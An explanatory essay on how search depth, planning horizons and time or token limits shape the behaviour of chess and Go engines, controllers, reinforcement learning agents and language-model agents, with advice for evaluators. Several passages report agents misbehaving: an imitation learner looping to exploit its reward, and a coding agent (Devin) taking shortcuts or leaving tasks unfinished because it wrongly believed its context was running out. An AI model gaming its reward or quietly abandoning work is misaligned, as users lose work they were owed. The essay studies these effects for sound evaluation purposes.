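In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promoting to a queen. A program searching three plies ahead pushes it at once, and Black can then give up a knight to stop it. White comes out ahead but still has to force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. Playing two quiet bishop moves first would have guaranteed the queen. Berliner compares the pawn to money in the bank, which the program should not spend before examining the different ways to spend it.

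This resembles the final burst of fishing in the fishery example. But the fleet has only one such burst, while a program with a short search can give up its advantages for immediate gains too early at any point in the game.

### Quiescence search and extensions

The obvious remedy is to avoid stopping the search in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's queen can take a rook that a pawn defends. A one-ply search counts a gain of 5, although Black will take the queen next and leave White 4 points down. Quiescence search continues past the normal depth limit, usually considering only captures, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate.

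The extra search takes time, so programmers have to restrict which moves it includes, and it misses threats that are not captures. In Berliner's position, the pawn move that traps the bishop captures nothing, so a captures-only search scores the bishop as safe. Marsland adds that simple versions handle forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate badly. He shows a position in which Black's queen is lost, but Black can put four pawns in the way, one after another. Each uses up two plies of the search, so even an eight-ply search may score the queen as saved.

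Another remedy is to search some lines more deeply than others. In the 1960s, Richard Greenblatt's program checked each new best line by extending it two plies. This exposes a threat that Black can carry out in one move, but not one that takes longer. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

Singular extensions, a more selective method, grew out of a 1986 tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, the game entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move each turn. Neither program's search could determine who was winning until they had played most of the sequence, and Bebe turned out to be in a lost position. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) developed the method in response and built it into ChipTest and its successor, Deep Thought. Deep Blue, the IBM machine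 that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used it.

The program first estimates the value of the best move, then searches the alternatives to a reduced depth to check whether any comes within a set margin of that value. If none does, the best move is "singular", and the program searches it more deeply. This counters many delaying tactics, because a sacrifice usually works by leaving the opponent a single good reply. Extending the search at that reply restores some of the plies that the sacrifice used up. The method does not help if the opponent has two good replies, since neither is singular.

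Finding singular moves also takes time. Moreland (1998) quotes a newsgroup message saying that Anantharaman found in 1990 that the extra time cancelled out the gain. This evidence is second-hand, and later programs used faster methods. The method added in 2009 to Stockfish, now one of the strongest engines, tests a move only if an earlier search has marked it as promising.

### Better evaluation where the search stops

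If the evaluation subtracted 3 for a trapped bishop, the program in the worked example would compare −3 with −4 and accept the loss, even with a four-ply search. Better evaluation can replace lookahead in this way, but programmers once had to write a rule for each pattern, and each rule slowed the search. Berliner's program, CAPS-II, relied heavily on chess knowledge. It often searched ten plies when the best programs searched about five, but it did not play a good complete game.

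Modern engines learn their evaluations from millions of games. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) measured what learning and search each contribute. They tested Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine built around a neural network, on 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces. The correct result of every such position is known, so they could count the moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table adds up their counts.

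| Neural network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak one with 400 simulations per move. With search, the strong network made a mistake about once in 29,000 positions. These were small endgames, so the rate is weak evidence about full games, but the comparison shows how much a good evaluation reduces the need for lookahead.

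### Forcing moves in Go

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them, and a group may be doomed many moves before the opponent takes it. In a pattern called a ladder, the defender can keep extending a doomed group across the board. Each extension postpones the capture and adds another stone to the loss.

Like Lc0, the strongest Go programs of the 2010s used Monte Carlo tree search, which has no fixed depth. The program simulates a limited number of continuations, runs more of them for promising moves, and averages the results. Early programs played each simulation to the end of the game with mostly random moves. Later programs stopped sooner and used a neural network to estimate who would win.

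These programs are known for making pointless threats when they are losing. Suppose a program really has a 5% chance of winning, and it makes a threat that would win the game if the opponent ignored it. If the opponent gives the wrong reply in 10% of the simulations, the average is

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%$$

The threat therefore appears nearly three times as good as a sensible move. A real opponent answers it, leaving the program back at 5% or lower with one fewer useful threat, and the program then makes another threat. More simulations should weaken the effect, because they concentrate on the correct reply.

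AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, made several moves of this kind in the game it lost, after its estimated chance of winning had dropped. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said the drop came at about move 87, although the program had made its mistake on move 79.

### Engines that do not finish won games

An engine with a clearly winning position can show the opposite fault and make no progress. Lc0 chooses moves for the best expected result, and a win on move 200 counts as much as a win on move 50. If every sensible move keeps the win, moves that bring it closer score no better than the others.

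Oliver Brausch, author of the chess engine OliThink, posted an example from May 2020 in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique*. Lc0 was playing Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won for Lc0 from move 40. On move 135, Lc0 promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen. On move 143, it let Stockfish take its last knight, which left Lc0 with a king and rook against a bare king. Lc0 took 49 moves to force mate from there, while perfect play never needs more than 16.

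In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In one game, Lc0 checkmated its opponent one move before that limit. Brausch says it generally played well only when the rule was about to apply, which makes the late improvement look like a response to a real deadline. One game isn't enough to prove that, but changing the limit from 50 moves to 30 would test it.

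In the same month, the developers announced in *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) a new network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game, so that the engine can choose a shorter win. They also hoped it would reduce aimless shuffling. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a maximum bonus of 0.03 for a shorter win, which applies only if the engine's score is above 0.80, where 1 is a certain win.

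The small cap keeps the engine from taking unnecessary risks to win sooner, because speed matters only between moves that are almost equally safe. A discount factor would also favour quick wins, but with γ = 0.99 a certain win 100 moves away is worth about 0.37, while a 50% chance of winning in ten moves and a 50% chance of drawing is worth about 0.45, so the engine would take the gamble.

### Where engines stand now

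The old traps no longer work on modern engines. Friedel wanted readers to experience playing a 1983 chess computer, so he tried limiting a modern engine in the web page to a thousandth of a second per move. The engine still won one of his test positions easily.

The top chess engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) now compete with different designs. Stockfish searches very deeply with a small, fast network, while Lc0 examines far fewer positions with a larger one. Lc0's developers report that Stockfish won their 100-game final in the 2024 Top Chess Engine Championship, with 31 wins, 17 losses and 52 draws. Uski reports in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* that Lc0 later won a fast match in the same competition by 50.5 to 49.5. In one game of that match, Stockfish had a winning position but ran out of time. A deeper search would not have prevented that loss, because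 searching takes time.

Friedel notes that some chess positions are still fairly easy for people and very hard for engines. A typical example is a fortress, in which the weaker side can hold out forever. The engine's evaluation may favour the stronger side at every depth, because nothing changes however far it searches.

### Short plans in control engineering

Receding-horizon control can have the same fault, because each plan covers only a short stretch of the future. In the earlier investment example, an agent can spend 4 in any step to raise its income by 1 in every later step. A controller that plans four steps at a time, counting the present one, calculates a return of 3 for a cost of 4. It gets the same result in every step, so it never invests. Over a 500-step run, it forgoes a profit of 122,760.

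A terminal value can stand in for the future the plan leaves out. If the controller adds 2 for each unit of income at the end of its plan, investing scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so it invests. The designer has to remove this bonus once the plan reaches the real end of the run, or the controller will invest when there is no longer time to recover the cost.

In 2000, the control engineer David Mayne and three colleagues published a survey of the conditions under which repeated short plans bring a system safely to a target state. At each step, the controller solves

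$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_N), \qquad x_N \in X_f$$

Here $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action, ℓ the cost of a step and *N* the length of the plan. $V_f$ is a terminal cost, and the constraint requires the plan to finish in a safe set of states, $X_f$. Inside that set, the designer must know a backup rule κ that keeps the system there and reduces the terminal cost by at least the cost of each step:

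$$V_f(x^+) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\kappa(x))$$

where $x^+$ is the next state under the backup rule.

The proof uses the fact that, after one step, the controller can always keep the rest of its old plan and add one step of the backup rule. By the condition above, this plan's cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. The best new plan is no worse, so the planned cost keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Without these terminal conditions, a controller could put off a high-cost correction at every step, much as the chess program puts off losing its bishop.

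Quiescence search resembles the terminal constraint because both allow stopping only in certain kinds of position. But chess programs have no backup rule that guarantees the value of those positions. Under the constraint, a short plan may be unable to reach the safe set, and the designer then has to lengthen the plan or enlarge the set. In tasks with the turnpike property, a sufficiently long plan can often do well without either terminal condition.

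### Varying lookahead and deadline separately

An evaluator can tell a short lookahead from a real deadline by changing one while holding the other fixed. The table shows how many times the investing controller would invest with no terminal value.

| Lookahead | 50-step run | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 45 | 95 |
| 50 steps | 45 | 95 |

With a lookahead of four steps, the controller never invests, even when the run is twice as long. Raising the lookahead to ten fixes this except in the last five steps before the deadline, wherever the deadline is set. Raising it further does not change those five steps, so the failure to invest there is caused by the deadline rather than a short lookahead.

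The short-sighted controller does not change its behaviour near the end, because it never invested. Improving an agent's lookahead can therefore make an end effect appear for the first time. An evaluator should not conclude from this effect that the improvement made the agent worse.

A lookahead fault can persist through several increases in search before it disappears. Haque and colleagues found an endgame position in which the strong Lc0 network chose the winning move without any search, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a move that only drew. The engine settled on the winning move from about 2,700 simulations. In another position, it needed about 12,000. An evaluator who tried only 400 and 800 simulations could rule out lookahead too early, so it is better to test several settings, including one far above normal.

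In theory, searching deeper can also make play worse. The Chessprogramming wiki describes Günther Schrüfer's result that, with simple win-or-lose evaluations, deeper search away from the main line can become less reliable if the value of too many positions depends on a single move. With 36 legal moves per position, this risk begins when the share of such positions reaches one in 36. If the evaluation is wrong at every depth, as in many fortresses, deeper search may change nothing. A fault that persists under deeper search is therefore an end effect only if it also shifts when the deadline does.

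### Agents without a depth setting

Language models have no setting for how many steps ahead they plan. With many models, an evaluator can increase the amount of reasoning before each action, but longer reasoning can also improve arithmetic, cause the model to detect the deadline, or use up a token budget. If more reasoning reduces a fault, a short lookahead is only one possible explanation.

It is easier to change how far away the consequences are. In the simulated shop, training an employee costs 300 and earns an extra 20 a day after a delay of five days. An evaluator could run the shop for 365 days and offer this training on the first day, then repeat the test with a delay of 60 days and an extra 23.60 a day. In both cases, the total profit is nearly the same and the deadline is far away. An agent that accepts the training with the short delay but refuses it with the long one may not be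 looking far enough ahead.

The agent may also prefer to have money sooner. The evaluator can ask a separate copy of the agent to forecast the shop's final balance with and without the training. If the forecasts are roughly right, the agent can work out the distant benefit when asked, so impatience becomes a more likely explanation. However, the playing agent may never have made that calculation.

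The deadline half of the test carries over more directly. The evaluator keeps the shop identical, tells some agents that it will run for 120 days and others 240, and records when each stops training employees. If they stop about 21 days before the end in both versions, the deadline explains it. If they stop around day 80 in both, the cause is more likely something that builds up from the start, such as a growing record of the run that the model handles badly. If the agents don't react to the deadline, the evaluator should repeat the test with the days remaining shown at every step, since the negotiating agents in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment rarely closed a deal in time when they knew only the total time.

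## Handling time limits when an agent is trained

An agent running the simulated shop might stop training employees after day 99, even in a test that lasts a year. If it learned the job in 120-day episodes, stopping then was correct, because later training would not have paid for itself before the episode ended. That reason does not apply in the longer test, but the agent has kept the habit. An evaluator who did not know about the 120-day episodes could easily mistake the habit for a short lookahead.

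Developers limit the length of training episodes to avoid wasting computing time on an agent that wanders in circles, and to expose the agent to more varied situations through frequent restarts. Whether the agent forms habits around the limit depends largely on how the learning algorithm treats the last step.

### The value of the last step

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, written $v(s)$, which estimates the return that the agent can expect from state *s*. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate for that state towards a target:

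$$y = r + \gamma\, v(s')$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the next state. Researchers call this kind of update bootstrapping, because the algorithm uses one of its own estimates to improve another. If the task terminates at this step, there is no further reward, so the target is *r*.

In the earlier example of a run that earns 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, the true value of every state is 100. Once the estimates are right, an ordinary step has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If a time limit stops the episode and the algorithm treats this as a termination, the target for the last step is 1.

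An agent that can tell how much time is left learns that value falls as the limit approaches, which gives it a reason to behave differently near the end. With 50 steps left, it estimates the value at about 40.

An agent that cannot tell the time sees the same state with a target near 100 on most occasions and 1 on others, and its estimate settles in between. If one update in every *T* comes from the last step, the estimate satisfies

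$$v = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)v$$

This gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and about 50 for episodes of 100. The agent behaves as if its discount factor were lower, so it undervalues distant rewards throughout the run and does nothing unusual near the end.

### Showing the clock or looking past it

Pardo and colleagues give one remedy for each kind of limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time remains. The value then depends on both the state and the number of steps left, *n*, counting the present one:

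$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at the time limit or any other end} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s', n-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This has the same structure as backward induction, except that the agent learns the values from experience instead of calculating them from known rules.

If the limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should bootstrap through it:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

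In the example above, the target for the last step is then 100, like all the others.

Bootstrapping through the limit works only if the estimate for the next state is reliable. An agent that always starts with an empty warehouse and trains for 300 steps may never see a full one, so its estimate of a full warehouse's value would be a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state widely enough for the agent to experience situations that would otherwise come up only late in a run.

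### What the agents of 2018 learned

Pardo and colleagues tested both remedies on small tasks, including a grid with two goals. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left, -1 for each move and 0 for staying put. Each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps.

The agent that was given the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent that bootstrapped through the limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is right if the episode can continue. A standard agent, with neither remedy, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to arrive. This was wrong for both the three-step task and the endless one.

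In another task, the agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine places from an exit, and earns a reward only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking raises this to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash, which ends the episode. The agent that knew the time left learned to overtake only when it was running late. Agents without that information learned a fixed mix of staying and overtaking for each position, and the mix varied between training runs.

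The best choice can change from queueing to overtaking in a single step. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and a failed attempt to overtake either causes a crash or leaves the car where it was. With two steps left, queueing first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for trying to overtake straight away. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queueing 50%. An evaluator who tested this driver only in short runs would see it drive far more dangerously than one who tested it in long runs.

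Hopper, the one-legged robot that dived forward as its time ran out, also came from these experiments. Its inputs included the time left in each 300-step episode, and the dive added a little distance to its score.

Bootstrapping through the limit produced a Hopper that could keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time, although its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps (Pardo and colleagues give 200 in one place and 300 in another). Agents trained on short episodes can therefore still perform well on long runs. In a related test, agents were trained in 50-step episodes to push a cube to a series of targets, then run for 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstrapped through the limit reached far more targets than the standard one.

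Other researchers later found similar benefits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same method, particularly for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the method to train walking robots and notes that other training code often avoids the problem by assuming that episodes never time out.

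### "Terminated" and "truncated" in code

Part of the trouble came from Gym, the popular software that preceded Gymnasium. It reported the end of an episode with one signal, "done", and recorded the reason in a separate field that many programmers never read. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, and found that only one handled time limits correctly.

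Gym 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The correct target uses only the first:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - \text{terminated})\, v(s')$$

The developers could have added the missing information to "done" without breaking existing programs. They decided against it because old code would have kept running with the same mistake. Programmers had to change their code for the new version, but they can still merge the two signals again and use the result in the formula.

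Code that separates the signals can still use the wrong next state. Many programs restart the environment as soon as an episode ends. As gxm's *Design Decisions* explains, the program may then receive the first observation of the next episode instead of the state the agent had reached at the time limit. If a robot was toppling over when time ran out, the program would use the value of standing upright at the start.

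The opposite mistake is to bootstrap past a real termination. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent then learns to expect rewards that don't exist. A walking robot might do little to avoid falling, because its value estimates include future rewards after a fall.

Any of these faults may not show up in an agent's training scores. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately corrupted the data passing between simulated tasks and a training program. In three runs of Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright, they reported every time limit as a termination. The final agents differed internally from those trained without the fault, but two checks of the learning curve detected no fault in any run. A step-by-step comparison of the records kept on each side of the connection exposed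 it in all three.

The faults also did little visible harm in these tasks. Across all the kinds of fault that Gou and Lu introduced, 723 of the 728 runs that passed both checks produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the normal average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail, which seems too strong as a general rule. The error matters most when much of an action's value arrives after the limit. When rewards follow quickly, the agent may learn much the same behaviour anyway.

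### Rewards that make an agent seek or avoid the end

Even with correct code, an agent can learn to prolong an episode or end it early. Termination has a future value of zero, so the agent gains by continuing when that is worth more than zero and by ending the episode when it is worth less. A survival bonus, which is a small reward for every step, therefore encourages the agent to keep going, while a step penalty encourages it to finish.

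Designers use survival bonuses to discourage walking robots from falling and step penalties to discourage delay, but both can produce unwanted behaviour. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an endless run has a discounted return of −100. An agent that has not yet learned to complete its task would then prefer to crash, even if crashing carried a penalty of 50. Survival bonuses can cause inaction. One of Pardo and colleagues' Hoppers, trained without a clock and with γ = 1, learned to stand still and collect its bonus.

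Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found a hidden version of the same problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the method they studied, a second program called the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions that look expert. One common reward, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and another, log *D*, is never positive. Both implicitly assign zero to everything after the episode ends, so the first acts as a survival bonus and the second as a step penalty.

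They illustrate the effect with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. By their calculation, moving from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30, reaching the goal earns about 0.48, and going back earns almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

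A positive reward can also make an agent look like a good imitator when it has learned nothing from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed *D* at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, where staying upright is a large part of the task. On two robot-arm tasks that were supposed to be finished quickly, agents trained with the same type of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

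The proposed solution is to have the discriminator score the final state too. The algorithm marks this state with an extra input and learns a reward for remaining in it, so finishing can have a positive or negative value depending on what the expert did. With this change, the agent quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

### Average reward for tasks that never end

If a task has no end, the developer can also change what the agent maximises. The average reward of a policy π is

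$$\bar r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state *s* and $r_\pi(s)$ is its average reward there. This objective needs no discount factor and has no last step.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that agents in continuing tasks should maximise average reward per step. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. If each choice takes five steps and the larger reward comes on the fifth, the larger reward averages 0.4 per step and the smaller one 0.2. An agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.84 will still take the smaller reward every time.

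Naik and colleagues argue that raising γ is harder than it seems, because the necessary value depends on how long actions take to have consequences in the task, which the developer usually doesn't know, and because many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

They also make a more fundamental argument about how the best policy is defined. The usual definition is the policy with the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another better elsewhere, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so one of them is always best or tied for best.

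But average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time. If two agents both end up earning 1 per step, and one of them first loses 10,000 while learning, their average rewards are identical. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, are sympathetic to average reward, but they point to finer undiscounted criteria that can distinguish such cases. The plain average would be a poor objective for an agent that could do serious damage once.

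Discounting may also be less of a problem in practice than Naik and colleagues suggest. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) judges agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, on the grounds that a γ close to 1 gives approximately the same result. *Reward Centering* (2024) makes high values of γ easier to use by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In the task that earns 1 per step, every centred reward is then zero, and so is the value of every state. Treating the time limit as a termination would therefore cause no error, but only because every state in that task is equally good.

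### Length limits on language models

Developers train language models to reason by having them answer questions with checkable answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

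Every answer has a maximum length in tokens. An answer that reaches it normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. GRPO has no value function to estimate what an unfinished answer would have been worth, so it cannot bootstrap through the limit. Developers have to change the reward for these answers or leave them out of training.

If the limit is far too low, the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on arithmetic puzzles with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off every answer. All the answers in a group failed alike, so none had an advantage over the others. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of answers were cut off and the model reached nearly the maximum reward.

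A less severe limit teaches the model to be brief. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a limit of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off roughly 40% of answers. For the first 100 training steps, the model's overall score rose mainly because it finished more answers within the limit. The accuracy of the answers it finished began to rise only later, so the early gains mostly didn't reflect better mathematics.

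*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested two alternatives to counting cut-off answers as plain failures. One, masking, leaves a cut-off answer out of the update, so the model learns nothing from it. Adding masking to ordinary GRPO raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

The other alternative is a soft penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer earns 1, so one of 18,432 tokens would keep half its reward. In a system that already included masking and one other change, the soft penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. It also gives the model an incentive to finish early that grows with length, an end effect the developers intended.

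Masking does not always help. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared it with penalising cut-off answers at several limits. Masking helped most at 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000, and did worse than the penalty at 32,000. *Part I* (2025), another comparison of training methods, offers a likely explanation. When the limit is generous, most of the answers that masking removes are unproductive, and a model should learn to avoid those.

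A higher limit does not always help much. In one experiment from *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), increasing it from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens raised average accuracy on mathematics tests only from 44.0% to 44.4%.

Models that learn to be brief in training can stay brief when the training conditions no longer apply. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models three problems at a time with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The models got credit for each correct answer they finished, even if the limit cut off the rest, so a long solution to one problem could leave too few tokens to finish another.

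Yang and colleagues then tested the models on single problems. The smaller model's answers had shrunk from an average of 15,336 tokens to 11,914, and the larger model's from 13,042 to 9,891, although there was no longer a second problem to save space for. Average accuracy rose slightly for both, but the larger model's fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025, one of the harder tests, a difference of only two questions. The comparison is with the same models before this training, so it doesn't separate the effect of sharing the limit from that of additional training of any kind.

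### Turn limits on agents

An agent on a long task may finish the work but be cut off before submitting it. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a coding agent to fix faults in real software, with limits on time, tokens and turns (at most 150 per run). Early in training, about 20% of runs reached a limit without submitting anything and scored zero. When the researchers tested the code from those runs, 24.3% had already fixed the fault, so the training treated nearly 5% of all runs as failures even though they had succeeded. In many of these runs, the agent had kept writing and repeating tests instead of submitting its work.

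Masking made training worse, and the agent's average reward kept falling until training collapsed. The developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, had recommended masking for stability. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its agent's longer preparation and harder training tasks, but does not test these causes separately.

One solution was to submit the agent's work automatically at the limit and give it half the usual reward if it was correct. The agent also saw how many turns it had left. This gave it a good reason to submit just before the limit, because using more turns didn't reduce the reward but being cut off halved it.

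The trained agent behaved much as expected from these incentives. Its runs clustered between 120 and 140 turns, whereas before reinforcement learning it had tended to submit earlier. It also fixed 61.4% of faults, up from 57.8%, so at least some of the extra turns were probably useful. Tests with limits of 100 and 200 turns would show whether the agent times its submissions by the countdown or, with the 200-turn limit, still submits near turn 130 out of habit.

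Other projects from 2026 treat cut-off runs differently:

- *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) leaves them out of the update but keeps their rewards in the group average. Suppose two runs finish correctly and score 1, and two are cut off and score 0. The average is 0.5, so training reinforces the finished runs. If the group contained only those two, neither would have an advantage. The agent therefore still learns to prefer finishing.
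- *SWE-MeM* (2026) trains agents to compress their own record of a task before it fills the available space. If a run overflows because the agent never did so, only the late steps at which it ignored the shrinking space count against it. Sensible work earlier in the run goes unpunished.
- *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives every unfinished run a reward of −0.5 because it cannot reliably judge incomplete behaviour. A careful agent that runs out of tokens gets the same penalty as a careless one, so the training could favour quick answers over further checks.

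### Questions to ask about an agent's training

1. How long were the training episodes, and did their length vary? If they all had the same length, the test should run well past it, because a habit tied to a particular step may appear there.
2. Could the agent tell how much time was left? If so, the evaluator should vary the displayed limit and check whether the agent's behaviour moves with it.
3. What did the training code do at the limit? For an agent with a value function, the developer should be able to show the line that calculates the target. If that line uses a merged "done" signal, the agent probably undervalues whatever comes after the limit.
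4. What reward did a cut-off run receive, and did it count in the update? A language model that scored zero for unfinished answers has had a reason to hurry, even if nobody intended to make it brief.
5. What share of runs reached the limit at the start of training, and what share at the end? A fall from 40% to almost nothing suggests that the agent adapted to the limit. If hardly any runs ever reached it, it probably taught the agent little.
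6. Did each step earn or cost something, and what did the agent get for ending early? The answers indicate whether to watch for stalling or for giving up.
7. What was the discount factor? At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so the agent may neglect distant consequences even if the code handled every time limit correctly.

Developers of commercial models rarely publish all of this. An evaluator can look for indirect evidence by plotting the lengths of many runs under a very generous limit. If many runs end just below a round number, such as 8,000 tokens or 150 turns, the agent may have been trained with that limit.

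## Setting step, token and time budgets for language-model agents

Regardless of the limits used in training, an evaluator has to set new ones for the test and decide what to tell the agent about them. The agent's beliefs about its limits can matter more than the limits themselves. An agent that wrongly thinks it is nearly out of tokens may hurry or give up.

### The limits an agent can meet

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes text, often including a command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the result. Several limits can interrupt this loop.

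| Limit | What happens when the agent reaches it | How the agent can know what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model stops writing, or the software shortens the record | From a count that the software adds, or by guessing |
| Tokens per response or per run | The response or the run stops | From a countdown, or by guessing |
| Turns | The run stops | By counting its earlier turns, if they are still in the record |
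| Money | The software makes no further requests to the model | By checking its spending, if it has access |
| Clock time | The software stops the run | By reading the computer's clock, if it knows the deadline |

The context window is all the text a model can use at one time, including instructions, documents, the results of commands and the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, gives the size as a million tokens for recent models and 200,000 for older ones.

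Many agents can keep working after their context window fills because they use compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. An agent that doesn't know about compaction may treat the end of the window as the end of the task.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive the size of their context window at the start and an update after each command (for example, 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining). For many newer Claude models, a developer can switch on the countdown described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which covers all the work the model does in response to one user request. This budget is a target, which the model may overshoot to avoid stopping halfway through an action. A separate setting imposes a hard limit on the length of each response.

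### Devin's imagined limit

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges* describes how the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Cognition's finding that the model summarised its work and made quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window. When the model believed it was running out of space, it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

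Cognition's remedy was to enable a million-token window but cap use at 200,000 tokens. The larger window returned the model to working normally, even though the model could never use the extra space. After 150,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window has 25% of its space left, while a million-token window has 85%.

This evidence comes from engineers rebuilding a product, not from a controlled experiment. The underestimates are puzzling because Sonnet 4.5 came with built-in tracking of its available tokens, according to Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. Giving a model the right number may not be enough to correct its estimate.

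Cognition reports in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) that the new model raised Devin's score on complete tasks by 12%. An evaluator who saw only that figure would have had no reason to suspect that the model was rushing some of its work.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Cognition nicknamed this behaviour "context anxiety", a term that describes what the model does and need not imply that it feels anything. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used the Tower of Hanoi to look for it in six models. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is simple, but *n* disks need at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so a full answer has at least 1,023 moves for ten disks and 4,095 for twelve.

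The researchers asked each model to write out every move for 270 puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. Another language model then searched the written reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model abandoned the puzzle after such a remark, and to a lack of ability if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures put down to context anxiety |
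|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

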